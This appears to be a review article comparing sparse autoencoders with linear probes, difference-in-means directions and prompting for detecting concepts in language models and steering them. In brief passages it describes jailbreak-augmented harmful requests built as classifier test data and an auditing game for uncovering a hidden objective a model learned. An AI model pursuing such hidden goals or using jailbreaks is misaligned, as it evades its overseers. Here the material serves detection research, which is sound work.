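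The team also tried to improve the probes by having a language model rank the eight latents by the relevance of their human-readable descriptions, then dropping the least relevant. This raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering task, but didn't help on a third task. These gains are small compared with what the probes had lost when the data changed. The larger problem was that even relevant latents were too narrow.

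### An advantage that depended on the baseline

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting text about biological weapons. Their probes max-pooled the latents, taking each one's highest value across the text instead of its value at the last token.

Max-pooling suits latents well. If a latent responds to pathogens, its maximum over a text shows whether the text mentions them. Each raw activation mixes many concepts, so its maximum has no such meaning, and max-pooled raw activations are a weak baseline.

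Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger one, an attention probe, which learns two directions, q and v. If x_t is the activation vector at token t, the probe's score is

Σ a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ exp(x_s · q)

The direction v measures evidence for the concept at each token, and q sets how much each token counts. If one word in a long message reveals the topic, the probe can learn to put most of the weight on that word.

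The team tried these methods on a random sample of 60 datasets. SAE probes limited to the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6%, which looks like a real improvement. When the baselines could use all the tokens too, the figure fell to 8.7%. (These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46, so the last drop may rest on only five datasets.)

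*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the team repeatedly found a promising SAE result, looked hard for a better baseline, and then saw the advantage disappear.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), both of OpenAI, report the most favourable results for SAE probes in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They used GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 latents, trained on more than 140 billion tokens. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat last-token probes at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. They did worse on the sentiment of film reviews with few labels, probably because the last token already holds most of that information.

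Tillman and Mossing found a simpler method than SAE probes that usually needed fewer labels. They added a question to the end of the text, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a linear probe on the last token of the longer prompt. With plenty of labels, this did about as well as SAE probes. It also generalized better to new kinds of text, where SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes in two of four tests. Their comparison doesn't include an attention probe, so it doesn't show that SAEs beat the best baseline that uses the whole text.

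Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing all the disagreement between such studies to pooling. The studies also differ in their choice of latents, classifier and baseline, so a positive result in one needn't contradict a negative result in another. For instance, one favourable study converted each latent to a yes-or-no value, but when Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, their SAE probes got worse.

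### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, even disguised ones. They thought a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and so would do better on new data.

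The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team added jailbreaks (instructions meant to trick a model into complying) to some of the harmful requests. It also made harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones asking how many words a dangerous request contains. The final test set used different source datasets, jailbreaks and ways of making harmless prompts look harmful. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples.

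A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B reached an AUROC of 1.0 on data like its training set and above 0.999 on shifted data. The best single sparse autoencoder latent couldn't fit even the training set. Probes with about five or more latents were nearly perfect on data like the training set but distinctly worse on shifted data. The team had predicted the opposite.

The team then tested two possible causes of the gap. The first was that the SAE's training data had contained no replies from the chatbot. Further training on real chats closed only about half the gap. The second possible cause was that the SAE lost information. To test this, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of latents involved. AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on shifted data, or 0.039 with the SAE trained on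 chats.

The fall of 0.048 means many more ranking errors. The original probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs, while the probe on the reconstruction did so in about 1 in 20. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered for new data, and a test on familiar data would hardly have shown the loss.

Some of the gap may have other causes. Harmful intent might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't isolate it. The SAE might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. It might also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as meaningful ones, in which case a sparse probe wouldn't favor the meaningful ones. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these were true but couldn't say how much each contributed.

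The linear probe scored above 0.999 on this task, so an SAE probe could at best tie it. The experiment can show that SAEs fall short, but testing whether they can outperform the linear probe would require a harder task.

The team decided to make basic research on SAEs a lower priority. This experiment alone wouldn't have been enough to change its priorities, but other groups had also reported negative results, including on removing dangerous knowledge from models. The team thought the field had invested too heavily in SAEs, though it still expected them to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. By December 2025, Nanda (2025), who heads the team, had described a wider change of direction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had given up on reaching a complete understanding of models and now judged its methods on measurable tasks linked to safety.

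### Linear probes also fail on new data

Linear probes don't always generalise as well as they did on harmful intent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect from a model's activations whether a question is answerable. The training data paired passages with questions, some of which couldn't be answered from the passage. They then tested the probes on other question sets, equations with missing variables, and questions about the ages of celebrities and of invented people.

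The best single latents of a Gemma 2 SAE reached about 80% accuracy on the original kind of question, and the linear probe reached about 90%. Both were inconsistent on new kinds of question. Several latents and the linear probe did well on equations. The linear probe did badly on celebrities, while a few of the latents did fairly well. The latents did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched the SAE again using the other datasets, they found latents that worked well on some of them but that the search on the original questions had missed. This is mildly encouraging for SAEs, because it suggests that the problem is partly how researchers choose latents. But the SAE has about 131,000 latents, and with that many, some will look good on a small dataset by luck. Combining latents also did no better on new data than the best single latent.

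### Is classification a fair test?

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued in a discussion that the DeepMind experiments don't test what people most want from SAEs. Even an SAE that broke activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few sensible concepts, and there was never a strong reason to expect that. A fairer test would have people read descriptions of the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use.

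This is a good objection to using probe results as a verdict on SAEs as a whole. It is less convincing as a defence of current ones. A reply in the same discussion was that a small gap would have been fine, but a large one suggests that the SAE hasn't found the right concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues' attempt to drop latents by description was also close to the test that Marks wanted, and it helped only a little. (They did only try it on three tasks.)

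The evidence is also narrower than three separate papers suggest, because all three relied mainly on Gemma Scope SAEs and the first two share authors. Better SAEs could in principle change the results, but when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, the newer ones did only slightly better, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) proposes a newer design that beats the available alternatives on SAEBench's probing test, but the gain almost disappears on the 113 datasets.

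Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained linear probes to detect the 4,096 most common features in their artificial data. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. So SAEs can do worse than probes even when the data contains real features, each with its own direction. But the probes had two million labelled examples, so this doesn't test how the two methods compare when labels are scarce.

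When labels are scarce, simple changes that don't involve SAEs can also improve probes. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied cases with one to ten positive examples and many negative ones. For their five best probes, training on all the negatives instead of only as many as there were positives raised AUROC by about 0.05 on both spam and dishonesty.

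### Sparse coding as a third competitor

Superposition gives a reason to think that linear probes have a weakness of their own. Suppose three concepts share two dimensions, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), and the task is to detect A. The training data contains only two combinations:

- A and B together give (1, 1), which has the label "yes".
- B and C together give (−1, 0), which has the label "no".

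A natural linear rule puts the boundary halfway between these points, answering "yes" when twice the first number plus the second exceeds 0.5. This classifies both correctly. When A and C appear together for the first time, they give (0, −1). The sum is then −1, so the rule answers "no", although A is present. Another straight line would classify all three points correctly, but nothing in the training data favours it.

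A method that knows the three directions and looks for the fewest positive amounts of them that add up to (0, −1) correctly finds exactly one A and one C, even though it has not seen that combination before.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on artificial data with up to 10,000 concepts. Sparse coding with the true directions was about 97% accurate on new combinations at every size. With learned directions, it beat linear probes by 92% to 83% when there were up to 500 concepts, but fell behind when there were many more. SAE latents never had a consistent advantage over raw activations.

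The main problem was the SAE's dictionary. Many of its directions were wrong, so replacing the encoder with a proper sparse coding algorithm didn't help much when the dictionary stayed the same. In the vision experiments of Coates and Ng, the encoder had mattered more than the dictionary, but those experiments measured only classification, and a dictionary can be good enough for that without matching any true set of features.

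On real language models the differences were small. The table shows average accuracy in percent on eight text-classification tasks.

| Method | Pythia, 70 million parameters | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 92.38 | 95.79 |
| Linear probe | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| SAE | 92.21 | 94.63 |

Sparse coding scores 0.17 points higher than the linear probe on both models but takes considerably more computation per input. The tasks don't include new combinations of concepts, where sparse coding should help most. A lead this small on eight tasks might also disappear on a broader set, as the newer SAEs' lead did. Even a good SAE probing score isn't strong evidence of a good dictionary, since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random parts lose only part of that score.

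### SAEs for finding unknown concepts

The main reply to these results is that classification is the wrong task for an SAE, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper now titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. In the tests that SAEs lose, the researcher names the concept beforehand and provides labelled examples. The same is true of AxBench, which tests detecting and steering towards named concepts. An SAE learns its latents without named concepts or labels.

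"Unknown" here means only that the researcher doesn't know which concept answers the question. For instance, newspaper editors who know what surprise is may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

Their main example is a method that Movva and colleagues developed for finding such patterns:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings, vectors that summarise whole texts.
2. Select the latents that best predict an outcome, such as how many readers click on a headline.
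3. Have a language model read texts that do and don't activate each selected latent and describe the difference.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example, that headlines about protests get more clicks. Researchers can then test the hypothesis without the SAE by directly labeling which headlines are about protests. Peng and colleagues argue that this makes an SAE's flaws less serious. A latent that misses a third of the protest headlines is a poor detector, but it can still lead researchers to a hypothesis that holds up when tested.

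Movva and colleagues backed this argument with experiments comparing their SAE method with simpler ones: selecting features from the embeddings without an SAE, prompting a language model for hypotheses, topic models, and counts of short phrases. The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful. This is the best evidence here that an SAE beats simple methods at something, but it comes from the same group that makes the general argument, and the prompting baseline will get stronger as language models improve.

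Social scientists have started to build on the method. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also concludes that SAEs are better for discovering concepts than for detecting them. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the second step to control for other variables, so that a latent isn't selected merely because it tracks something the researcher already knows about.

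### Would a simple method have found it too?

The SAE classification experiments produced several accidental discoveries, which are a good test of this argument.

One concerned CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were in fact mislabelled, such as "He will can go", which the dataset lists as grammatical. The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. (People checking CoLA had earlier disagreed with 13%, so the language models were probably too strict in some cases.)

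The team later found that logistic regression led to the same discovery. When they sorted the sentences by how confidently the classifier disagreed with each label, obviously mislabeled sentences came out at the top. One of them, "An example of these substances be tobacco", was in the top five for both methods.

The latent was much more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences whose labels the vote had contradicted, but any classifier that follows the labels less closely tends to look better on these sentences. The original labels score zero on them by definition, and a coin flip would score 50%. On all the sentences, the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate, so the latent must have been worse on the correctly labelled ones.

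The other discoveries were about punctuation. In a dataset of human and AI writing, one latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same cue with their logistic regression classifier. They ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation.

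Smith and colleagues found that one of their best latents for detecting harmful intent responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Removing this and other accidental differences before their main comparison also helped the linear probe. They weren't sure they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone. Comparing character counts between the datasets would probably have revealed it in seconds.

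A simple method could have made the discovery in all three cases, but researchers made it first with an SAE, and a cue is much easier to find when you know it's there. An SAE also separates several cues into different latents, whereas a probe combines them into one direction. Using an SAE can take little work, because public SAEs with ready-made descriptions exist, and a researcher can use them to inspect a dataset meant for a different model.

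Comparisons with simple baselines are also needed for harder discovery tasks. Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams tried to uncover a hidden objective that a language model had learned in training. SAEs seemed useful for this, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well. Outside auditors often can't use that baseline because they lack access to the training data.

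An SAE did add something in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies one to a model trained on signals from a neutrino detector. The SAE gave separate readings for clean and auxiliary activity, while PCA, which also needs no labels, found a similar pattern but merged the two into one direction. However, a linear probe predicted the size of the error in the model's estimate of a neutrino's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, and no single latent passed the paper's tests for this task.

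## Sparse autoencoders against prompts and average differences

Steering means changing a language model's output by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. For an activation vector h, a direction w and a strength α, the steered vector is

h′ = h + αw

Every SAE latent has a decoder direction that can serve as w. In a well-known 2024 example, Anthropic researchers amplified one latent and got replies about the Golden Gate Bridge. Such demonstrations made steering one of the main reasons given for using SAEs, but a prompt can also make a model talk about a particular subject.

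### The difference-in-means direction

A simpler way to get a direction is to collect texts with and without a concept and subtract one average from the other:

w = (average of h with the concept) − (average of h without it)

Suppose each of a model's activations is a pair of numbers. Two texts about baseball give (3, 2) and (5, 4), and two other texts give (0, 1) and (2, 3). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, 2), so the difference-in-means direction is (3, 1). Adding it to the other texts' activations turns (0, 1) into (3, 2) and (2, 3) into (5, 4), which are the activations of the baseball texts.

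A linear probe trained on the same four texts may find a different direction. The direction (1, −1) leaves the widest gap between the groups, because the first number minus the second is 1 for both baseball texts and −1 for both ordinary texts. It is excellent for detecting baseball texts but poor for steering. Moving the average ordinary text, (1, 2), the same distance along it gives about (3.2, −0.2), which lowers the second number even though baseball texts have a higher one on average.

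### How AxBench works

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with these methods, prompting and fine-tuning. It used Gemma Scope SAEs on two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE latents, mostly written by small OpenAI models. Each concept therefore came with a latent that was supposed to represent it.

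For each concept, the team built a training set of 144 texts, at a cost of less than a cent:

1. GPT-4o-mini answered 72 ordinary instructions while working the concept into its replies. These are the positive examples.
2. The Gemma model answered 72 other instructions normally. These are the negative examples.

In the detection task, each method scores about 72 new texts on whether the concept is present. Some are hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini wrote using a related word in an unrelated sense. For baseball, a hard negative might be a text about bats, the animals.

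In the steering task, the model answers ten general instructions for each concept at each of 14 steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 separately for whether it includes the concept, relates to the instruction and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For example, ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3/(1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. Half of the instructions determine the best strength for each concept, and the reported score comes from the other half.

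The prompting baseline relies on a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to write a prompt that tells the Gemma model to bring up the concept, sometimes with examples. For detection, "prompting" means asking GPT-4o-mini whether the concept is present, without using Gemma's activations.

### The scores

The table gives detection scores (AUROC) averaged over the four layers, and steering scores out of 2. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make the positive examples more likely.

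| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B, layer 10 | Steering, 2B, layer 20 | Steering, 9B, layer 20 | Steering, 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
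| SAE | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Difference-in-means beats the SAE at both detection and steering, but its lead in steering is much smaller. In a concept-by-concept comparison of steering, with ties counted as half a win, difference-in-means beats the SAE 58.7% of the time overall and only 52.2% on layer 31. Prompting beats the SAE 94.5% of the time, and it also steers far better than difference-in-means.

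The linear probe is among the best detectors and one of the worst steering methods, as in the example with (1, −1). So good detection is weak evidence that a direction will steer. Jørgensen and Hansen, whose reply to AxBench comes below, similarly argue that because an SAE's encoder serves to detect, the decoder is the more natural source of steering directions.

### Was the comparison fair?

The list of concepts gave the SAEs an advantage, because every concept on it came from one of their own latents. But the latents' descriptions were often poor. Wu and colleagues say that Neuronpedia's descriptions lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the SAEs' results. A latent that responds to something other than the concept in its description will fail both tests, even if it represents that other thing perfectly.

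The simple methods also had labelled examples. To make the comparison fairer, the team used the same 144 texts to pick the latent that best detected each concept. This raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 and closed about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. The SAEs had therefore scored low at detection mainly because the wrong latents had been chosen. In steering, however, choosing latents this way slightly lowered the average score.

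A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 in detection, so even an SAE with a well-chosen latent barely beat it. The high score also suggests that the synthetic texts are easy to tell apart. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a method trained on them can learn to detect the difference in style between the two models. The hard negatives make this shortcut less effective because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. The SAE's latents weren't trained on these texts, so they couldn't learn the shortcut.

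Two other possible handicaps for the SAEs seem less important. The SAEs for the 2B model came from the version without instruction tuning, but the SAEs also trail on the 9B model, where the layer-20 SAE came from the instruction-tuned version. The other possible handicap is steering by adding a latent's direction, since some researchers clamp the latent to a fixed value instead. But when the team tried clamping, the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.088.

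*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) argues against using a fixed list of concepts, since unsupervised methods each discover different ones. Its steering test uses the concepts each unsupervised method finds and trains a separate difference-in-means direction on them. This is fairer to a method that finds unexpected concepts, but it doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept that the SAE lacks.

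### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that latents shouldn't be chosen for steering based on the text that activates them, because a latent that responds to a word doesn't necessarily make the model produce that word.

They first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens as a summary of what the latent should promote. Two measures use this list:

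- The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on the list.
- The *output score* comes from amplifying the latent while the model reads "In my experience,". It takes the listed token that now ranks highest, multiplies its probability by a factor that is close to 1 for high ranks, and subtracts the same quantity without amplification.

A latent in layer 8 of one Gemma model responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.822, but its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school", as if "primary" had come just before. A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few latents score highly on both measures. High input scores are common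 in early layers and high output scores in late ones.

Arad and colleagues then steered Gemma-2-9B with AxBench's concepts, using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. They report scores of 0.546 on layer 20 and 0.470 on layer 31, compared with AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods.

Much of that improvement did not come from the filter, because the SAEs already scored 0.293 on layer 20 and 0.387 on layer 31 in the paper's own rerun without it. The filter multiplied those scores by about 1.9 and 1.2, respectively. It closed about a third of the remaining gap to AxBench's prompting scores on layer 20 and about an eighth on layer 31.

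Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they sampled different instructions, or because language-model judges are unstable. (They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge.) The scores may also have risen because they average each rating over a concept's replies before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each reply. Averaging first can never lower the score, and it can raise it. Suppose one reply includes the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the reverse, with 0, 2 and 2. Scored separately, both get 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2.

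They didn't rerun the other methods under the new conditions, so their filtered SAE scores aren't comparable with AxBench's figures for LoRA or ReFT-r1.

The filter also changes which concepts the average includes. In their broader sample of latents, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. If the filter removes a concept's only latent, the SAE can't steer towards that concept, but the average leaves the failure out. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) applied a slightly stricter quality threshold to AxBench results. The average gain from steering with PCA directions rose from 96% to 119%, but only because the stricter threshold excluded concepts for which PCA steering worked poorly.

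*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects latents by another measure of their effect, which is how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score on Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, from 0.171 to 0.399. Of the three models tested, the largest, Gemma-2-9B, had the smallest relative gain.

### Better labels, and easier concepts

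Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the machine-written descriptions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange add to their posts. The pipeline measures how well each latent's activity predicts each tag, drops rare tags and latents with low output scores, and keeps the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum.

With these pairs, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several forums, but stayed below prompting. On the concept rating alone, it nearly matched prompting. Removing the output score from the pipeline hurt performance only modestly, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the human labels.

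This doesn't necessarily contradict AxBench, where using labels to choose latents didn't improve steering at all. AxBench fixed the concept and looked for the best latent, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched all combinations for concepts that some latent already matched well. Their result is good evidence that an SAE contains some latents that steer well and have accurate names, but much weaker evidence about the chance of finding one for a concept chosen in advance.

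These tags were also easier concepts than Neuronpedia's descriptions. Prompting scored higher on them, probably because "baseball" is simpler to follow than a long description of a token pattern. LoRA would probably have scored higher too, but its score comes from AxBench's original concepts. When the pair steered with 100 random latents and their original Neuronpedia descriptions, the results were broadly in line with AxBench's, which suggests that AxBench hadn't simply run its SAEs badly.

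They consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow prompts. This unfairness matters when testing whether a latent represents its concept, but matters less to someone who just wants the model to talk about baseball.

### Steering with many latents

AxBench steers with one latent per concept, but a concept may be spread over several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) combined many latents, chosen by comparing their activity on examples of wanted and unwanted output. It tested four existing ways of choosing the latents on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B.

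These methods are closely related to difference-in-means. If W_dec is the decoder matrix and z the list of latent values, then

W_dec (average z with − average z without) = average x̂ with − average x̂ without

The right-hand side is the difference-in-means direction for the SAE's reconstructions. Keeping only some of the latents filters that direction, ideally removing accidental differences between the two sets of examples. (The formula in the paper differs slightly, but the idea is the same.)

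The filtering often helped. On Llama-2-7B, ordinary difference-in-means raised the success rate for controlling sentiment from 38% to 45%, while the four SAE methods reached 45% to 66%. For reducing toxic language, difference-in-means reached 68% and the SAE methods 72% to 81%. The results on Gemma-2-2B were closer. All four SAE methods did better than difference-in-means on sentiment and toxicity, but slightly worse when two sources of knowledge conflicted, with 58% to 60% against 60.3%.

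SAEs can beat difference-in-means when both have labels and the SAE can use many latents. The comparison has no prompting baseline. The choice of latents could also be better. When Liu and colleagues replaced half of the top 100 latents with random ones ranked slightly lower, some of the resulting sets did better than the original. Their method adds latents whose directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones, and it raised the success rate in every comparison, usually by one or two points.

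### Newer models and harder tasks

*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the output-score paper, tested concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. The researchers chose SAE latents using labels. For the concept of animals, a good method should make the model mention a variety of them, so the main score adds a diversity rating to AxBench's three ratings.

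They pull the activations part of the way towards points sampled from the region that each method associates with the concept, instead of adding a fixed direction. For an SAE, the points are combinations of decoder directions, centred on zero. For difference-in-means, they tried a single direction and a version with several directions, centred on the average activation for the concept. The table gives scores out of 2 for days of the week.

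| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference-in-means, one direction | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Difference-in-means, several directions | 1.81 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Prompting | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

On three of the four models, SAE latents and a single average difference are practically tied. Both score well below the version centred on the concept's average, and no method consistently beats prompting.

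Appapogu and colleagues also included a partly random baseline, which keeps the concept's average but scatters the points around it in random directions. Across all six concepts on Gemma-3-1B, it scored 0.84 on AxBench's original measure, compared with 0.43 for SAE latents and 0.41 for a single average difference. On this model, knowing where the concept's examples lie helped more than having learned directions. The baseline did much worse on the other models, so the directions do matter there.

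Newer SAEs have produced some encouraging results against weaker baselines. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the SAEs in AxBench, on Gemma-3-12B. Amplifying two or three latents linked to a language improved average accuracy on three multilingual tests. Scaling the activations, or amplifying individual activation values instead of latents, helped much less. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, comes with two examples of steering. In one, the developers traced unwanted Chinese text in an English reply to a single latent and suppressed that latent to remove the Chinese. Prompting might well have fixed the reply too, but it can't identify the latent responsible.

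*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests practical instructions instead of topics, but its SAE results cover only the older Gemma-2-9B. In one test, the model receives a question without the instruction, and steering alone must make it answer in lowercase, in one sentence, without commas, with a closing question or with a fixed closing sentence. The next table compares results on this test with those on some of the paper's other tasks, in percent.

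| Task | No steering | SAE | Difference-in-means | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 0.5 | 19.2 | 33.4 | 89.9 |
| Deciding whether to use a tool | 38.7 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 65.7 |
| Completing the task after that decision | 20.5 | 24.0 | 25.3 | 45.3 |
| Judging whether an action is safe | 33.8 | 33.8 | 38.4 | 48.9 |

The SAE scores two points higher than difference-in-means on tool decisions and lower in the other three comparisons. Both score far below prompting in every comparison. The hardest instruction was to end with the exact words "Hope this helps!". Every activation-steering method failed it every time, on all three models Cai and colleagues tested.

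## Why the comparison had to be made again

The comparisons in the earlier sections run from 2009 to 2026. The table sets the main ones side by side.

| Study | Random or simple substitute | What the researchers kept | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrett and colleagues, 2009 | Random filters | Later operations, trained classifier | Accuracy, Caltech-101 | Random 62.9%, sparse-learned 63.7% |
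| Saxe and colleagues, 2011 | Random filters | Pooling, trained classifier | Accuracy, NORB | Random 95.2%, trained 96.1% |
| Coates and colleagues, 2011 | K-means instead of a sparse autoencoder | Patches, pooling, trained classifier | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | K-means 77.9%, autoencoder 73.4% |
| Coates and Ng, 2011 | Random patches instead of a learned dictionary | Soft-threshold encoder, trained classifier | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Patches 78.1%, sparse coding 78.5% |
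| Heap and colleagues, 2025 | Random weights throughout the language model | SAE design, text, scoring pipeline | Fuzzing score | Random 0.87, trained 0.85 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, 2026 | Random decoder directions | Language model, trained encoder | Accuracy of a one-latent probe | Random 0.69, trained 0.72 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025 | Ordinary classifiers instead of SAE latents | Activations, labels | AUROC on 113 tasks | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
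| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | A prompt or an average difference instead of a latent | Language model, list of concepts | Steering score out of 2 | Prompt 1.08, difference 0.32, SAE 0.19 |

Heap and colleagues' figures come from only 16 latents per version of their largest model, so the random model's small lead is not evidence of a real difference.

### What the two periods share

In both periods, much of the performance came from the parts that researchers kept when they made the features random. On Caltech-101, the accuracy of two stages of random filters fell from 62.9% to 33.7% when Jarrett and colleagues removed contrast normalisation. Coates and Ng found that the choice of encoder mattered more than the choice among most dictionaries, and Korznikov and colleagues got useful latents from random decoder directions by training an encoder to go with them. Using more features also helped.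 Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the number of features, and a few of 73,728 random latents will match a concept by chance. The rest came from the data, because photographs contain edges and a word starts with the same vector every time it appears.

The vision and SAE studies are less alike in what the researchers randomised. Heap and colleagues randomised the underlying network and trained the SAE on its activations as usual, a test with no counterpart in the vision studies. The frozen decoder is much closer to the dictionary swaps of Coates and Ng.

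The measures differ even more. Vision researchers scored accuracy, and an accurate classifier is useful whatever its features look like. When random filters nearly matched learned ones, a practitioner could skip training the filters and lose little accuracy. SAE researchers mostly score how readable a latent is, or how faithfully the SAE reconstructs the activations. A readable latent is useful only if it reflects something the model learned, so when an SAE scores as well on a random network, that suggests the score doesn't measure what the model learned.

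*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) quotes Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, who made random features popular in machine learning, on their two reactions to a random method that works. In a good mood, they thought random features were powerful. In a sombre mood, they thought "that problem was trivial. Even random features cracked it." Vision researchers mostly had the first reaction, and SAE researchers mostly had the second.

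The last two rows of the table are more like the vision studies, because detecting a concept and controlling a model's output are useful in themselves. But in the vision studies, K-means learned from the same unlabelled patches as the autoencoder it beat, while a linear probe learns its direction from labels that the SAE never had in training, and a prompt names the concept.

### Bigger networks seemed to settle the matter

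After 2012, vision research moved from learning features on unlabelled image patches to training whole networks on ImageNet's labels. That shift may have made the old results seem specific to small datasets, which could explain the long gap before researchers repeated the comparison.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski and colleagues included random filters because they found the Caltech-101 result striking. Random layers did badly on ImageNet, and layers trained on a different kind of image did better. To test this, the team trained networks on man-made objects and reused their layers for natural ones, and vice versa. Reusing nearly all the layers this way lowered accuracy by about 25 points, compared with 8 when the two sets of categories were similar.

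To test whether overfitting explained the contrast with Caltech-101, the team retrained its own network on smaller and smaller versions of ImageNet.

| Training images per category | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| 1,300 (all of ImageNet) | 55.2% |
| 1,000 | 54.1% |
| 750 | 51.5% |
| 500 | 47.6% |
| 250 | 38.4% |
| 100 | 0.1% (chance) |

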